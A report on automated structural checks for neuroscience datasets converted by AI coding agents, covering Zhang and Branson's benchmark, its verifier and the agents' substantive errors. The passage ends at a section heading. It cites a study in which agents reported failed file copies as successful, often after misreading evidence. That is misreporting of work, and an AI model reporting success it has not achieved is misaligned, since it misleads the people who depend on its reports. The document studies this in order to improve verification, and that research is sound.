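# Automated structural checks on research datasets built by AI agents

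## What the agent is asked to build and what the verifier sees

Coding agents are programs in which a language model reads files, writes code, runs it and responds to the results. Scientists now give them the slow job of turning the raw data behind a study into a dataset that someone else can analyse. Laboratories store recordings in whatever arrangement suited the original experiment, so somebody has to work out what each file contains, align streams recorded at different rates, remove unusable stretches and save the rest in a common layout. *NeuroConv*, which presents a software library for converting 47 formats of neural recording into one standard, describes conversion as a significant bottleneck.

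When the agent reports that it has finished, a researcher has to decide whether to build an analysis on the file it produced. Checking the conversion by hand often takes longer than prompting the agent for the next job, so researchers may be tempted to skip it. *Scrub Data* (2026), which describes a system for tracking agents' edits to data, calls this "vibe curating" and cites evidence that even minor changes in data preparation can alter scientific conclusions. According to *Scientific Data Skills* (2026), an agent may pick the wrong files, misread their contents, or carry an unsupported assumption into the later analysis.

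A verifier is a program that automatically tests the agent's output and records a pass or fail for each check, which gives a first assessment with little effort. Structural checks cover the files, their layout, the pairing of variables with those of a reference dataset, and the number of categories a variable can take. They don't test whether the values are right. A dataset can have a flawless layout and still contain the wrong source variable, or a movement trace that is misaligned in time with the neural activity. Such mistakes in what the data mean or contain are substantive errors. Measuring how many of them structural checks miss requires datasets for which someone has already worked out a good answer.

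### Eight mouse datasets and one task

*Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) assembled such a collection from eight recent papers that report recordings from large populations of neurons in behaving mice and came with data and code. In some experiments the mouse makes decisions with its head held still; in others it runs through a virtual corridor or moves freely. Some laboratories used electrodes and others used calcium imaging, which films neurons as they light up with activity. Two of the datasets come from large consortia, the International Brain Laboratory and the Allen Brain Observatory, which document their data well but require special software to access it. The other six include files in the field's shared format, Neurodata Without Borders, and custom Python and MATLAB files.

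A session is one recording sitting, and experimental trials are the repeated events within it, such as one pass down the corridor. In this report, "trial" on its own means one complete run of an agent on one dataset. The table gives the size of each dataset as Zhang and Branson converted it.

| Dataset | Animals | Sessions | Experimental trials | Neurons | Variables to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
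| Allen2P | 37 | 236 | 71,242 | 41,390 | trial outcome, running speed, pupil diameter, image name, image change |
| Lee2025 | 7 | 207 | 8,187 | 69,744 | position |
| Majnik2025 | 6 | 41 | 1,090 | 20,445 | motion energy |
| Sosa2024 | 11 | 152 | 12,216 | about 138,000 | position, speed, lick, distance to reward, reward location, reward outcome |
| Chen2024 | 28 | 173 | 90,860 | 69,453 | choice, outcome, early lick, tongue height |
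| Hasnain2024 | 14 | 44 | 13,762 | 1,954 | context, outcome, lick direction, tongue velocity, paw velocity, motion energy |
| Zhang2025 | 135 | 441 | 188,740 | 72,417 | prior, choice, wheel speed, motion energy |
| Zhong2025 | 19 | 89 | 37,728 | about 4,105,000 | licking, position, running speed, visual stimulus |

Most names combine a first author and a year. Allen2P is the Allen Observatory's two-photon imaging data. Zhang2025 uses the International Brain Laboratory's data, and the benchmark's first author is a different Zhang.

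For each dataset, the agent receives the raw data, the paper, the released analysis code and a text file with the most relevant passages of the methods. It must write a script, `convert_data.py`, that turns the raw data into a single file, `converted_data.pkl`. Zhang and Branson supply code that uses this file to train a decoder, a model that predicts what the animal was doing or seeing from the activity of its neurons. They kept the decoder as simple as they could. Because every session has different neurons, the decoder first maps each session's activity onto ten shared dimensions, then applies one linear classifier per variable across all sessions. Classifiers predict categories, so continuous quantities such as running speed must first be divided into categories by a rule given in the instructions, such as cutting a session's values at certain percentiles.

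Zhang and Branson call the task mundane and bounded, which they see as an advantage because success is easier to define here than in the more creative parts of research. The need for a second kind of grading, described later, shows that defining success is still not easy.

### Two rounds of trials

The first round used two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Each agent ran three times on each of the eight datasets, for a total of 48 trials. The repeats are meant to measure how much one agent's work varies under the same instructions. Every trial ran in its own container, a sealed-off software environment, with internet access, one graphics processor and a 24-hour limit.

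In early tests, agents often guessed the meaning of a field from its name and skipped basic consistency checks, so Zhang and Branson wrote a prompt of about 5,400 words with a 14-step workflow. Following it, the agent reads the code, explores the data, reads the paper, and keeps a running file of notes on all three. It has to resolve any disagreement between these sources before it writes the script, and it converts a sample of two sessions before the full dataset. The trials therefore measure what agents can do with careful guidance and full reference material, not what they can do with a two-line request.

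Zhang and Branson later repeated the exercise with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, again with three trials per agent and dataset. They kept the verifier and the expert solutions but revised the prompt to let agents depart from the original paper's processing when training a decoder requires it. For five datasets, the new prompt also substantively changes definitions that the earlier one left less explicit, such as separate categories for missing values ("no lick", "not visible") or how to split a session into experimental trials. Directly comparing the two rounds therefore mixes the effect of better models with that of clearer instructions.

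Stronger models have come out since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version in the second round. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), which tests the related task of investigating biological data, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored between 79% and 81% in early November. Neither result translates into a score for data conversion, and Zhang and Branson report no trials with these later models, so their pass rates are best read as results for slightly older agents. The choice of model affects what a given check can detect much less than it affects pass rates.

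### The layout of the converted data

The converted file holds a Python dictionary, which stores items under names. Three entries, `neural`, `input` and `output`, contain the data itself. Each is a list of sessions, and each session is a list of experimental trials.

Under `neural`, each experimental trial is a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per time bin, a short slice of time. For example, if a session has 200 neurons and four-second experimental trials, 50-millisecond bins produce matrices of 200 rows and 80 columns. The instructions call for bins of the same length in all sessions and require at least two experimental trials per session, because the decoder's evaluation depends on it.

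Input variables are context that the decoder receives alongside the neural activity, such as the time since a cue or the contrast of a picture. Output variables are what the decoder must predict. Both can vary from bin to bin or hold one value for the whole experimental trial. Outputs must be categories, coded as whole numbers starting from zero, and the entry `output_values` lists what each number stands for. In the imagined session, lick direction might take the values 0, 1 and 2, with the names "left", "right" and "no lick". If the agent swaps "left" and "right", the file's shape stays the same.

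Other entries are labels that give the names of the input and output variables, the animal in each session, and the brain region of each neuron. The last entry holds metadata, including a description of the task, the bin length, the event that defines time zero, and the start and end of an experimental trial relative to that event.

### Checks against the specification, checks against a reference

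Zhang and Branson ran their trials in Harbor, a framework for evaluating agents. According to Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, a Harbor task consists of instructions, a software environment, an optional reference solution and a test script that the verifier runs. Under Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)*, the agent and verifier work in the same container, and the instructions must not contain test answers. The agent therefore works from the specification, while the verifier also has the expected results.

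The checks on files and layout require only the specification. For example, they test whether `converted_data.pkl` exists and whether every session under `neural` has a counterpart under `output`. A program can run these checks on any dataset, including one that no expert has converted. The agent can run many of them before it submits its work, because the decoder code it receives has a mode that only verifies the format.

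Variable matching and class counts also need a reference solution, which is a dataset and conversion code that human experts wrote as the standard of comparison. Zhang and Branson wrote one for each of the eight datasets, along with a document that gives the code and the reason for every decision. Variable matching pairs each of the agent's variables with exactly one reference variable, using a score that combines their names and values. The class-count check then compares the number of categories that each output variable can take.

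This boundary depends on the instructions. If they list every category of a variable, as the revised prompt does for some variables, a program could count the classes without a reference. The benchmark's verifier still uses the reference for this check in both rounds.

A researcher with a new dataset usually has no expert conversion to compare with the agent's, since she would have little need for the agent if she did. She can therefore test only the files and layout. Projects with access to experts can check more. In *Automated Data Readiness for Scientific AI*, Wilkinson, Anantharaj and colleagues (2026) validated automatic conversions of climate, protein, materials and fusion data against references from domain experts.

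A file that fails the layout check breaks a written rule, while one that fails a comparison with the reference disagrees with a single expert solution, which also involved choices.

Any check can give a false pass, where it accepts a dataset with an error that matters, or a false alarm, where it rejects a dataset over a defensible choice. A shopkeeper who checks deliveries by their labels will accept a jar of salt marked "sugar", which is a false pass. If the shopkeeper orders two one-litre bottles of milk and sends back four half-litre bottles because the number of bottles is wrong, that is a false alarm.

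### Grading the decisions as well as the dataset

Besides checking structure, the benchmark's verifier compares summary statistics, such as the number of sessions and neurons, with those of the reference data. It also tests whether a decoder trained on the agent's data is roughly as accurate as one trained on the reference data. These three checks make up the outcome metrics.

Zhang and Branson added a second kind of evaluation because the instructions leave many conversion decisions open, often with more than one defensible answer. For example, one input variable in Majnik2025 could be in seconds or minutes. The prompt named no unit and the choice doesn't affect the decoding task, but a comparison of numerical ranges treats the two as different. Allen2P is a harder case because its two types of microscope recorded at about 11 and 31 frames per second. The reference solution leaves each recording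 at its own rate, and Zhang and Branson accept resampling everything to 30 frames per second as a defensible second choice. Resampling may deserve more credit than that, since the general format rules ask for bins of equal length in all sessions. Outcome metrics can also be too lenient with poor decisions. Very coarse time bins can raise decoder accuracy even though they remove much of the change in neural activity over time.

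They therefore broke each conversion down into small questions, such as which experimental trials to keep, which raw variable to use and how to align it with the neural data. Each of the agent's answers received a process rating on a five-level scale:

- *incorrect*: the solution is wrong;
- *concerning*: the solution is not strictly wrong but could make the data worse or less robust;
- *ok*: the solution is valid, though not ideal;
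- *match*: the solution agrees with the reference;
- *better*: the solution improves on the reference.

An evaluator can use the top grade to record that the agent did better than the expert, a result that a check for agreement with the reference would mark as a failure.

The eight datasets produced 206 questions. The first round ran six trials per dataset, which gave 1,236 decisions. Zhang and Branson each rated all of them independently, in random order and without seeing which agent had made which decision. Because they had also written the reference solutions, their ratings do not independently test those references. In the second round, AI judges with access to the references replaced the human raters.

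## Checking the files and their structure

A verifier can only test what the agent leaves on disk, so it first checks that the files exist. In Zhang and Branson's benchmark, five files must exist and not be empty. The verifier also records whether the agent saved six logs, but a trial can pass without them. The logs contain the printed output from conversion, format checking and decoder training, once for a sample of two sessions and once for the full dataset.

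The instructions are stricter, since the main prompt lists all eleven files as required. Zhang and Branson also tested short prompts without the step-by-step workflow, and in the revised short prompt they ask for only two files.

| File | Contents | Main prompt | Revised short prompt | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `convert_data.py` | conversion script | required | required | required |
| `converted_data.pkl` | full dataset | required | required | required |
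| `sample_data.pkl` | two converted sessions | required | not requested | required |
| `CONVERSION_NOTES.md` | the agent's notes and decisions | required | not requested | required |
| `README.md` | guide for users of the data | required | not requested | required |
| six log files | printed output of the programs | required | not requested | recorded only |

An agent that follows the main prompt but skips the logs therefore passes the check despite breaking its instructions. This leniency is easy to defend because nobody needs the logs to use the data, but a reviewer may want them more than the README, since they contain the warnings the agent saw. Anyone building a similar verifier can avoid the mismatch by generating both the prompt and the test from one list of files.

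Zhang and Branson write that the most common error in the file check was a missing README, but their trial-by-trial results don't show this. None of the 48 trials in the first round failed the file check, and the only failure in the second round came from a run that delivered no converted data. They may be referring to other runs, since the paper's summary of computing costs lists about 475 trials across all prompts and models, and the trial-by-trial results cover only 96 of them. Of the rest, 126 used the revised short prompt, which doesn't ask for a README. If the same verifier scored those runs, an agent could follow its prompt exactly and still fail the file check for leaving out a README.

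That is only a guess, and its weakness is that the same prompt doesn't ask for the notes or the sample data either, so those files should be missing about as often. Zhang and Branson released the verifier's output for every trial, and counting the missing files under each prompt would show which runs the remark describes. Documentation from Transluce, a research lab whose software imports Harbor results, lists a `verifier` subfolder in each Harbor trial folder.

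### What an existing file can hide

A file can exist and have a plausible size but still be the wrong file. Suppose an agent converts all the sessions, notices that it has dropped the last time bin of every experimental trial, corrects `convert_data.py` and forgets to run it again. The file check passes, although the dataset in the folder is still missing those time bins.

The agent could also save the sample under the name of the full dataset. The script's `--sample` option converts only two sessions, and the output file name is a separate argument, so one careless command could cause this. The result would pass the structure check too, because a dataset with two sessions is valid. Only comparing the number of sessions with the expected number would reveal the mistake.

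Sometimes the delivered script isn't the one that made the data. An agent may fix a last problem interactively and save the dataset from there, without adding the fix to `convert_data.py`. The benchmark's workflow can also break the script, because its final step instructs the agent to move its analysis scripts into a folder called `cache`. If `convert_data.py` imports one of those scripts, it stops working, and no later step runs it again.

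The logs have a similar weakness. The commands in the prompt write error messages and normal output to the same log, so a conversion that crashes halfway still leaves a non-empty log.

The same kind of superficial evidence can mislead agents when they check their own work. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, had agents based on seven language models copy a file to a named storage site and confirm that it had arrived. Each agent had 30 seconds, and an independent program checked the site every three seconds. In 21 of 56 trials without artificial delay, agents reported success although the file had not arrived by the deadline. In 20 of those cases, the agent had looked at the state of the system before reporting. Four times it mistook the nonzero total size of the parent folder for the size of the file. In five other cases it took the successful submission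 of the transfer job as proof that the data had arrived.

### Stronger tests, from cheap to expensive

The easiest check to add compares the modification times of the script and the dataset, and takes almost no computing time. If the script is newer, the agent may have changed the code without running it again. The times are only reliable if nobody has copied the folder in a way that resets them. The agent may also have edited only a comment, so a newer script is a reason to look more closely but shouldn't fail the dataset by itself.

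The next step is to load the file, which catches files that were only partly saved or that have the right name but the wrong format. The benchmark's verifier has to load the data for the structure check anyway. Large recordings take longer to load and can need a lot of memory. Zhang and Branson gave each container 64 GB, but Zhong2025, with its roughly four million neurons, needed a limit of 240 GB. Loading a `.pkl` file is also a security risk, because Python can run code hidden in the file while opening it. A researcher should therefore load an agent's file in an isolated environment, as the benchmark does.

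The verifier can then check whether the agent left out any recordings by comparing the raw recordings that should appear in the dataset with those the agent used. This requires a link from each converted session back to its source file. The benchmark's format doesn't require one, but it allows extra metadata and suggests a field for information about sessions. Asking the agent to use this field for the link would make missing recordings much easier to find than counting sessions does. Counts can match by accident, for instance when an agent omits one session and includes another twice.

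A checksum is a short code computed from every byte of a file. If one byte changes, the code almost certainly changes too. Checksums can confirm that the raw data stayed the same during conversion, or that the file a colleague downloads is the one the verifier tested. They are not useful for comparing the agent's dataset with the expert's, because two correct conversions will almost never be identical byte for byte.

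In the file-copying experiment, Orzechowski and colleagues checked only that the destination had the expected number of bytes, so a corrupted copy of the right length would pass. They note that a checksum offers stronger assurance, but that the program can enforce it only if the written condition includes it. A dataset verifier is likewise limited to the checks it contains. If a prompt tells the agent to leave the raw files alone but no check covers this, the dataset can pass even if the agent changed them. Zhang and Branson addressed this risk by making the raw data read-only.

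The most demanding of these tests is to run the script again. The verifier puts the script, any modules it needs and the raw data into a clean environment, produces a new dataset and compares it with the delivered one. This catches an outdated dataset, a script that no longer works and a script that never produced the delivered data. The verifier should compare the datasets array by array and allow for tiny numerical differences. Parallel processes may add numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits and therefore the checksum, although the data are the same for any practical purpose.

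In the benchmark, a rerun would usually take an acceptable amount of time. Under the main prompt, agents must speed up any conversion they expect to take longer than 15 minutes, while a typical trial in the first round took about an hour. The tests that Zhang and Branson describe don't include a rerun. A faster check would run the script on its two sample sessions and compare the results with the same sessions in the full dataset. This works as long as the script processes each session separately. If it divides running speed into categories using percentiles of the whole dataset, the sample will have different cut-off points, and the two results can differ without either being wrong.

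Even an exact match on a rerun shows only that the script produces the dataset. If the script reads the wrong variable, it will do so again on the rerun, and the output will still match.

### The rules of the layout

Once the files are present, the verifier passes the data to a format validator, a function that checks the layout against the written specification. Zhang and Branson treat any failure here as fatal for the trial. The rules go from the outermost level of the file inwards, and most of them follow from what the decoder needs to run.

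The validator first looks for the dictionary's eleven required entries: three with data, seven with labels and indices, and one with metadata. It then checks that sessions and experimental trials are nested correctly.

The validator checks that each experimental trial contains numerical arrays of the right type and number of dimensions. With *N* neurons and *T* time bins, the neural matrix has the shape *N* × *T*. If all *d* input variables and *k* output variables change over time, the input and output matrices have the shapes *d* × *T* and *k* × *T*. If a variable has a single value for the whole experimental trial, the decoder code repeats that value across the time bins.

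These shapes must be consistent. *N* may differ between sessions but not within one, because the decoder learns a separate mapping for each session's neurons. *T* may differ between experimental trials, but within a trial the neural data and any time-varying variable must have the same number of bins. The numbers of input and output variables must stay the same throughout the dataset because all sessions share the same classifiers.

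The codes of an output variable with *C* classes must be whole numbers from 0 to *C* − 1. The validator can work out *C* from the class names in `output_values`, so it can't check whether *C* is the right number of classes.

The metadata rule tests whether the required information is present. A program can easily confirm that a task description exists, but not that it is accurate. *Assessing the AI Readiness of Construction Datasets* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combined automatic scoring with manual verification to rate 21 public datasets on attributes such as metadata completeness. The automatic suggestions agreed with the manually verified scores 90.5% of the time. That is a good rate for a first pass, but a person must still correct about one score in ten.

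Some written rules can't be tested from the layout. The instructions require time bins of equal length in every session, but the metadata contain only one bin length for the whole dataset, and the matrices have no timestamps. The validator therefore can't distinguish a session with 100-millisecond bins from one with 50-millisecond bins. To test this rule, a verifier would need the start and end time of each experimental trial so that it could divide the trial's duration by the number of bins.

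### Breaking a small dataset

An invented dataset illustrates these rules. It has two mice with one session each. The input variable is whether a cue is on, and the output variable is running speed, with the classes "slow" (0), "medium" (1) and "fast" (2). The mouse in session 1 has three recorded neurons and the mouse in session 2 has two.

| Session | Experimental trial | Neural matrix | Input matrix | Output matrix | Speed codes |
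|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 × 4 | 1 × 4 | 1 × 4 | 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 × 5 | 1 × 5 | 1 × 5 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 × 4 | 1 × 4 | 1 × 4 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 × 4 | 1 × 4 | 1 × 4 | 0, 1, 2, 2 |

This dataset passes, with all labels and metadata in place. The second experimental trial of session 1 is one bin longer than the others, which the format allows.

If the agent leaves out the `output_values` entry, the check for required entries fails. A missing entry is the easiest kind of fault to find and repair.

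Now suppose the entry is back, but the agent has joined the two experimental trials of session 2 into one long recording. The session's neural data are a single 2 × 8 matrix where the format requires a list of matrices, so the nesting check fails. The agent could silence the error by putting the long matrix in a list and doing the same for the inputs and outputs. The nesting would then be correct, but the session would have only one experimental trial, which breaks the written rule that a session needs at least two.

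A third mistake is to swap rows and columns. If the first neural matrix of session 1 becomes 4 × 3, it has four neurons where the session's other matrix has three, and three time bins where the output has four, so the check for consistent axes fails. The check would miss the swap if the session had four neurons and every experimental trial had four time bins, because a square matrix keeps its shape when its rows and columns are swapped. Real recordings of hundreds of neurons are unlikely to have equal numbers of neurons and time bins, but a verifier that only compares shapes can't rule out a swap when they do.

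Finally, the agent might number the classes from one, so that "slow", "medium" and "fast" become 1, 2 and 3. The check on integer codes would then fail, because 3 is outside the permitted range. But if neither mouse had ever run fast, the file would contain only the codes 1 and 2, both permitted, and the check would pass even though every slow bin was labelled "medium".

If someone repaired all four faults and then randomly shuffled the speed codes across the time bins of each session, the file would still have the required entries, the correct nesting and the same matrix shapes, and every code would still be between 0 and 2. The number of bins in each class would also stay the same, so comparing summary statistics wouldn't reveal the shuffle. But the codes would no longer be related to the neurons' activity, which would make the dataset worthless for its purpose. In a dataset of realistic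 size, a decoder trained on these codes should do about as well as guessing, which is 33% balanced accuracy with three classes. The benchmark's decoder test can therefore catch damage on this scale that no layout rule can detect.

### What established validators enforce

Scientists and software developers have long used structural validators, and the established ones have much the same limits. JSON Schema is a language for describing what a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data, must contain. A schema can require certain entries, fix the type of each value, limit a number to a range and restrict a text field to a list of permitted words. It suits rules about one part of a file at a time. The standard has no general way to require that two lists in different parts of the file have the same length, so comparing axes, as the benchmark does, requires ordinary code.

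High pass rates on such checks are common. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) gave 56 short data tasks to nine configurations of older models, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Sonnet 4. The models had to answer in a single response without running code. On the reporting tasks, a verifier checked the entries, types and nesting of a JSON report against a schema, and also checked selected values. With no guidance beyond the task itself, the models passed these tasks 97.6% of the time.

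On the data preparation tasks they passed 57.1% of the time. For some of these, Huang's verifier compared every row with the correct table. For others it tested only columns, row counts, missing values and date formats. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so the gap in pass rates can't be attributed to the verifiers alone. One failure shows what a structural test would miss. The task was to fill in missing ages with the median, but the model followed general notes it had also received and copied the previous value instead. Both methods leave a column without gaps, so a test for missing values would accept either.

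Neuroscience has its own validators. The Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) schema names the standard objects in a file and specifies their types and dimensions. A separate tool, NWB Inspector, looks for common mistakes, such as a list of timestamps that doesn't match the length of the data. Laboratories still define much of the data's meaning. Zhang and Branson give the example of the table of experimental trials, a standard NWB object whose columns laboratories can name themselves. A column called `trial_outcome` could record what the animal did, whether it received a reward, or something else, and would be valid in each case.

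The Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS) is a standard for organising brain scans and related recordings. Its validator relies heavily on file names and folders, and it checks accompanying descriptions for required fields. It expects a table of events to have columns for the start and duration of each event, but laboratories can choose their own labels for different kinds of event. The validator distinguishes errors from warnings, and a missing README only causes a warning. That seems a better fit for a documentation file than a simple pass or fail, which treats a missing README the same as a missing dataset.

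A valid source file doesn't seem to reduce the agent's risk of error much. Zhang and Branson saw no clear pattern of better performance on datasets in NWB or on those from the large consortia, though eight datasets are too few to exclude a modest benefit. For the four datasets that have an official software library, they also tested a prompt that required agents to read the data through it. Agents complied in 47 of 48 trials, but the requirement had no significant effect on their scores.

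### Giving the agent the test

The agents in this benchmark could check and correct at least the format of their work before submitting it. The main prompt told them to run the decoder code's format check, `--verify-only`, on the two-session sample and then on the full dataset. They had to fix all errors, and either fix each warning or explain in their notes why they couldn't. After any repair to the script, they had to repeat the affected conversion and all the checks in that step.

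In the two main rounds, every trial that delivered converted data passed the format check. Given the instructions, this mostly shows that the agents could read an error message and fix the fault it described. It doesn't show that they understood the layout at the first attempt, and it is even weaker evidence that they understood the experiment.

Letting agents run the validator still makes sense. A researcher wants a usable file and has little reason to care how many attempts it took. An agent also can't pass by editing its own copy of the validator because, according to the prompt, testing will use the reference version of the decoder code.

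One could measure how well agents understand the format by counting the errors in their first validation run. The full records of the agents' actions, which Zhang and Branson released, are a better source for this than the saved logs, because the command in the prompt overwrites the old log each time the agent repeats the check. The benchmark can't show how agents would do without the validator, because all of its prompts included the decoder code.

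Orzechowski and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in their file-copying task. On a single day, they ran 56 trials with the original prompt and 56 with a prompt that added the exact destination, the success condition, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking until the copy succeeded or time ran out. The number of trials that failed to meet the success condition fell from 23 to 8. Some of this improvement probably came from the more precise instructions, since agents sent ten files to the wrong destination with the original prompt and none with the new one.

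The agents' reports improved much less than their work. With the original prompt, they described all 23 unsuccessful copies as complete. With the extra information, they still described six of the eight remaining unsuccessful copies as complete. A researcher who gives the agent the test therefore still has to run it on the final file, outside the agent's control, even if the agent reports that everything passed.

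Once an agent has worked through a check in this way, any errors left in the file are more likely to be ones the check can't detect. If the validation log is clean, a reviewer gains little by looking at the layout again. It is more useful to review the choice of variables and their alignment, which the validator doesn't check.

### The trial that stopped on its own check

The only file failure in the second round came from Claude Code with Opus 5, in its second trial on Sosa2024. The conversion worked on the two sample sessions, but on the full dataset a consistency check the agent had written found a mismatch and halted the program. The agent worked out what was wrong but ended its session without correcting the code or converting the full dataset.

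Zhang and Branson counted this trial as a failure on every check and every other outcome metric. Their summary lists 11 of 15 structural checks as passed on Sosa2024, but the trial-by-trial results show ten. Failure is still a fair score, because the task was to deliver a converted dataset. The agent's other two trials on the same data passed every outcome metric, so it was able to do the conversion.

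The agent in the failed run did include a useful sanity check, which stopped a faulty conversion before it could produce a complete-looking file. The main prompt and its revision both require such checks, for example that the number of experimental trials agrees across arrays. An agent without one might have saved the mismatched data, and if the shapes happened to fit, the output would have passed both the file check and the structure check. A researcher who looked only at those two results would then prefer that run to the failed one, even though its data were wrong.

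A missing file can have different causes. In one run that required official software libraries, Codex couldn't find the full table of experimental trials for Zhang2025 and stopped without a solution. Zhang and Branson had to end five runs of another agent program after long unproductive stretches, some spent idle or waiting for input, and scored whatever it had produced. The verifier can't distinguish these cases by checking for `converted_data.pkl`. It would help to record which files are missing, the exit status of the last conversion, and the final error message.

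Outside a benchmark, a halted run is often easy to recover. In another part of their study, Orzechowski and colleagues withheld the "complete" status until their independent program had confirmed the copy, and started a recovery procedure if it hadn't. The first attempt failed in 29 of the 56 trials without an artificial delay, but all 29 trials eventually succeeded. Sixteen needed a new attempt by the agent, and the other 13 only needed another check of the storage site. Copying a file is much simpler than converting a neuroscience dataset, but the agent on Sosa2024 had already diagnosed its problem, and a researcher working with it could have told it to fix the code and run the conversion again.

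## Errors that pass the structural checks

Substantive errors were common in the first round of trials, although every trial delivered its files in a valid layout. In the human ratings that Zhang and Branson later used to test AI judges, 159 of the 1,236 decisions (about 13%) count as mistakes because the rater called them incorrect or concerning. That is a little over three mistakes per trial.

They sorted the mistakes by hand into five categories, with a sixth for cases that fitted none of them:

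- *filtering*: the agent keeps or drops the wrong experimental trials, neurons or sessions;
- *time resolution*: it chooses unsuitable time bins or combines streams recorded at different rates badly;
- *processing*: it finds the right raw data but turns them into the requested variable by a poor procedure;
- *assumption*: it believes something about the data without checking;
- *variable name*: it makes a wrong assumption because a name is misleading.

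Most of the mistakes were in programs that ran without crashing. A crash usually leaves evidence, such as a missing file or an error in a log, but a program that runs smoothly with a wrong assumption about the data produces a normal-looking file.

This section covers six of the worked examples in the paper's appendix. In the remaining one, Claude Code reversed the labels for left and right choices in all three of its trials on Zhang2025.

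| What went wrong | Dataset | Trials affected | Category | Other outcome metric that reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time alignment | Majnik2025 | 2 of 6 | processing | none in one trial, decoder accuracy in the other |
| Source variable | Hasnain2024 | 4 of 6 | variable name | none that separates right from wrong |
| Time resolution | Allen2P | 2 of 6 | time resolution | number of time bins |
| Unit of grouping | Allen2P | 6 of 6 | variable name, assumption | number of sessions |
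| Selection of neurons | Zhong2025 | 3 of 6 | filtering | number of neurons |
| Cleaning | Chen2024 | 2 of 6 | processing | decoder accuracy in one trial |

### A movement signal stretched to fit

In Majnik2025 the decoder has to predict motion energy, a measure of how much the mouse moves from one video frame to the next. Each image of the neurons triggered one camera frame, so the two recordings should be equally long, but in some sessions the camera dropped a few frames. According to the dataset's README, the gaps can be found from either the timestamps or a list of the intervals between frames. If frames normally arrive 33 milliseconds apart, a 67-millisecond interval means that one frame is missing there. The correct procedure is to locate each gap and fill it by interpolating between the neighbouring values.

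Claude Code did this in its first trial, and Codex did it in all three of its trials. In its second and third trials, Claude Code instead spread the existing samples evenly over the session, as if the camera had run slightly slow throughout.

Ten invented frames are enough to show the difference. The mouse twitches once, at frame 7, and the camera has dropped frame 5.

| Imaging frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
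|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera recording | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | missing | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap located and filled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even stretch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nine samples spread evenly over ten frames lie 1.125 frames apart. The mouse's twitch is the sixth sample, so it lands at position 1 + 5 × 1.125 = 6.625 instead of 7. Interpolation then splits the twitch between frames 6 and 7, so in the converted data the mouse starts moving one frame early and the peak is a third lower.

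A sample's timing error depends on where the camera dropped frames. Suppose the camera recorded *N* samples, numbered from 0, and dropped *D* frames, *d* of them before sample *i*. The sample belongs *d* frames later than its number suggests, but the stretch moves it by *i* × *D* / (*N* − 1) frames. If the dropped frames are spread evenly over the session, these two amounts are nearly equal and the error is small. If the dropped frames are all near the beginning, most of the session is off by up to *D* frames. With three dropped frames, that would be a tenth of a second, which hardly matters for slow changes in behaviour but could ruin an analysis of whether neurons fire before or after a movement.

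If the agent had left the motion signal too short, the check that it has as many time bins as the neural data could have exposed the problem. Stretching the signal makes the lengths match, which removes the only structural sign that frames were missing. The stretching doesn't change the variable's name or the number of classes.

The published results imply that the other outcome metrics missed the error in one of the two trials. On this dataset, Claude Code passed 15 of 15 structural checks, 9 of 9 dataset statistics and two of three decoder tests, and two of its three trials passed end to end. The only failure was therefore one trial's decoder test. Relative to the reference, decoder accuracy was 1.545 in the first trial, 1.293 in the second and 0.938 in the third. The pass mark is below the reference's average accuracy, so the first two trials must have passed and the third must have failed.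 The second trial therefore passed every outcome metric with a misaligned signal.

The two faulty trials had the same alignment error, but the second reached about 39% decoder accuracy and the third 28%. Something besides alignment must have differed, so the third trial's failure on the decoder test can't be attributed to alignment alone. The second trial's accuracy was also low compared with the three correctly aligned trials that have a decoder score, which all reached 46% or 47%. It passed because the reference decoder reached only 30%, where guessing gives 20%. All the agents had chosen lengths for the experimental trials and time bins that differed from the reference's, which may explain part of the gap between their accuracies and the reference's.

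In the second round, all six trials on Majnik2025 passed every outcome metric. Given what happened in the first round, those passes don't prove that the agents aligned the signal correctly.

### The side the mouse licked

In Hasnain2024, a mouse receives an instruction to lick left or right, and one of the output variables is the side it actually licked. The raw data contain two true-or-false fields, `R` and `L`, which store the instruction but look like records of licks.

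An agent can recover the side the mouse actually licked in at least two ways. Claude Code's first trial combined the instruction with the outcome, inferring a right lick if the instruction was right and the mouse succeeded, or if the instruction was left and the mouse failed. Codex's second trial looked up the first recorded lick after the signal to respond. The other four trials copied `R` into the output.

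| Instruction | Outcome | Side licked | Label copied from `R` |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | correct | right | right |
| left | correct | left | left |
| right | error | left | right |
| left | error | right | left |

The copied label is wrong only on trials where the mouse makes a mistake, so the error is hard to notice when the mouse is well trained. Someone who used the dataset to study mistakes would find none, because the recorded instruction always matches the lick.

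The files and layout are the same with either label. The variable has the expected name and the values "left" and "right", so it pairs with its counterpart in the reference. If the mouse errs about equally often on both sides, the share of each class also stays about the same. All six trials failed the class-count check, including the two correct ones, because the reference has a separate class for missing data. A reviewer therefore could not have used that failure to tell which versions had the wrong lick direction.

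Decoder accuracy was no better at separating the faulty trials from the correct ones. The four faulty trials scored between 1.04 and 1.07 times the reference, while the two correct ones scored 1.105 and 0.976. One reason is that the wrong labels match the right ones wherever the mouse succeeded. The neurons may also carry information about the instruction, which would make the wrong variable decodable. Codex's second trial was correct but had the lowest accuracy of the six. It had kept only 12 of the 44 sessions, so its score may reflect lost data.

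### Averages that remove the signal

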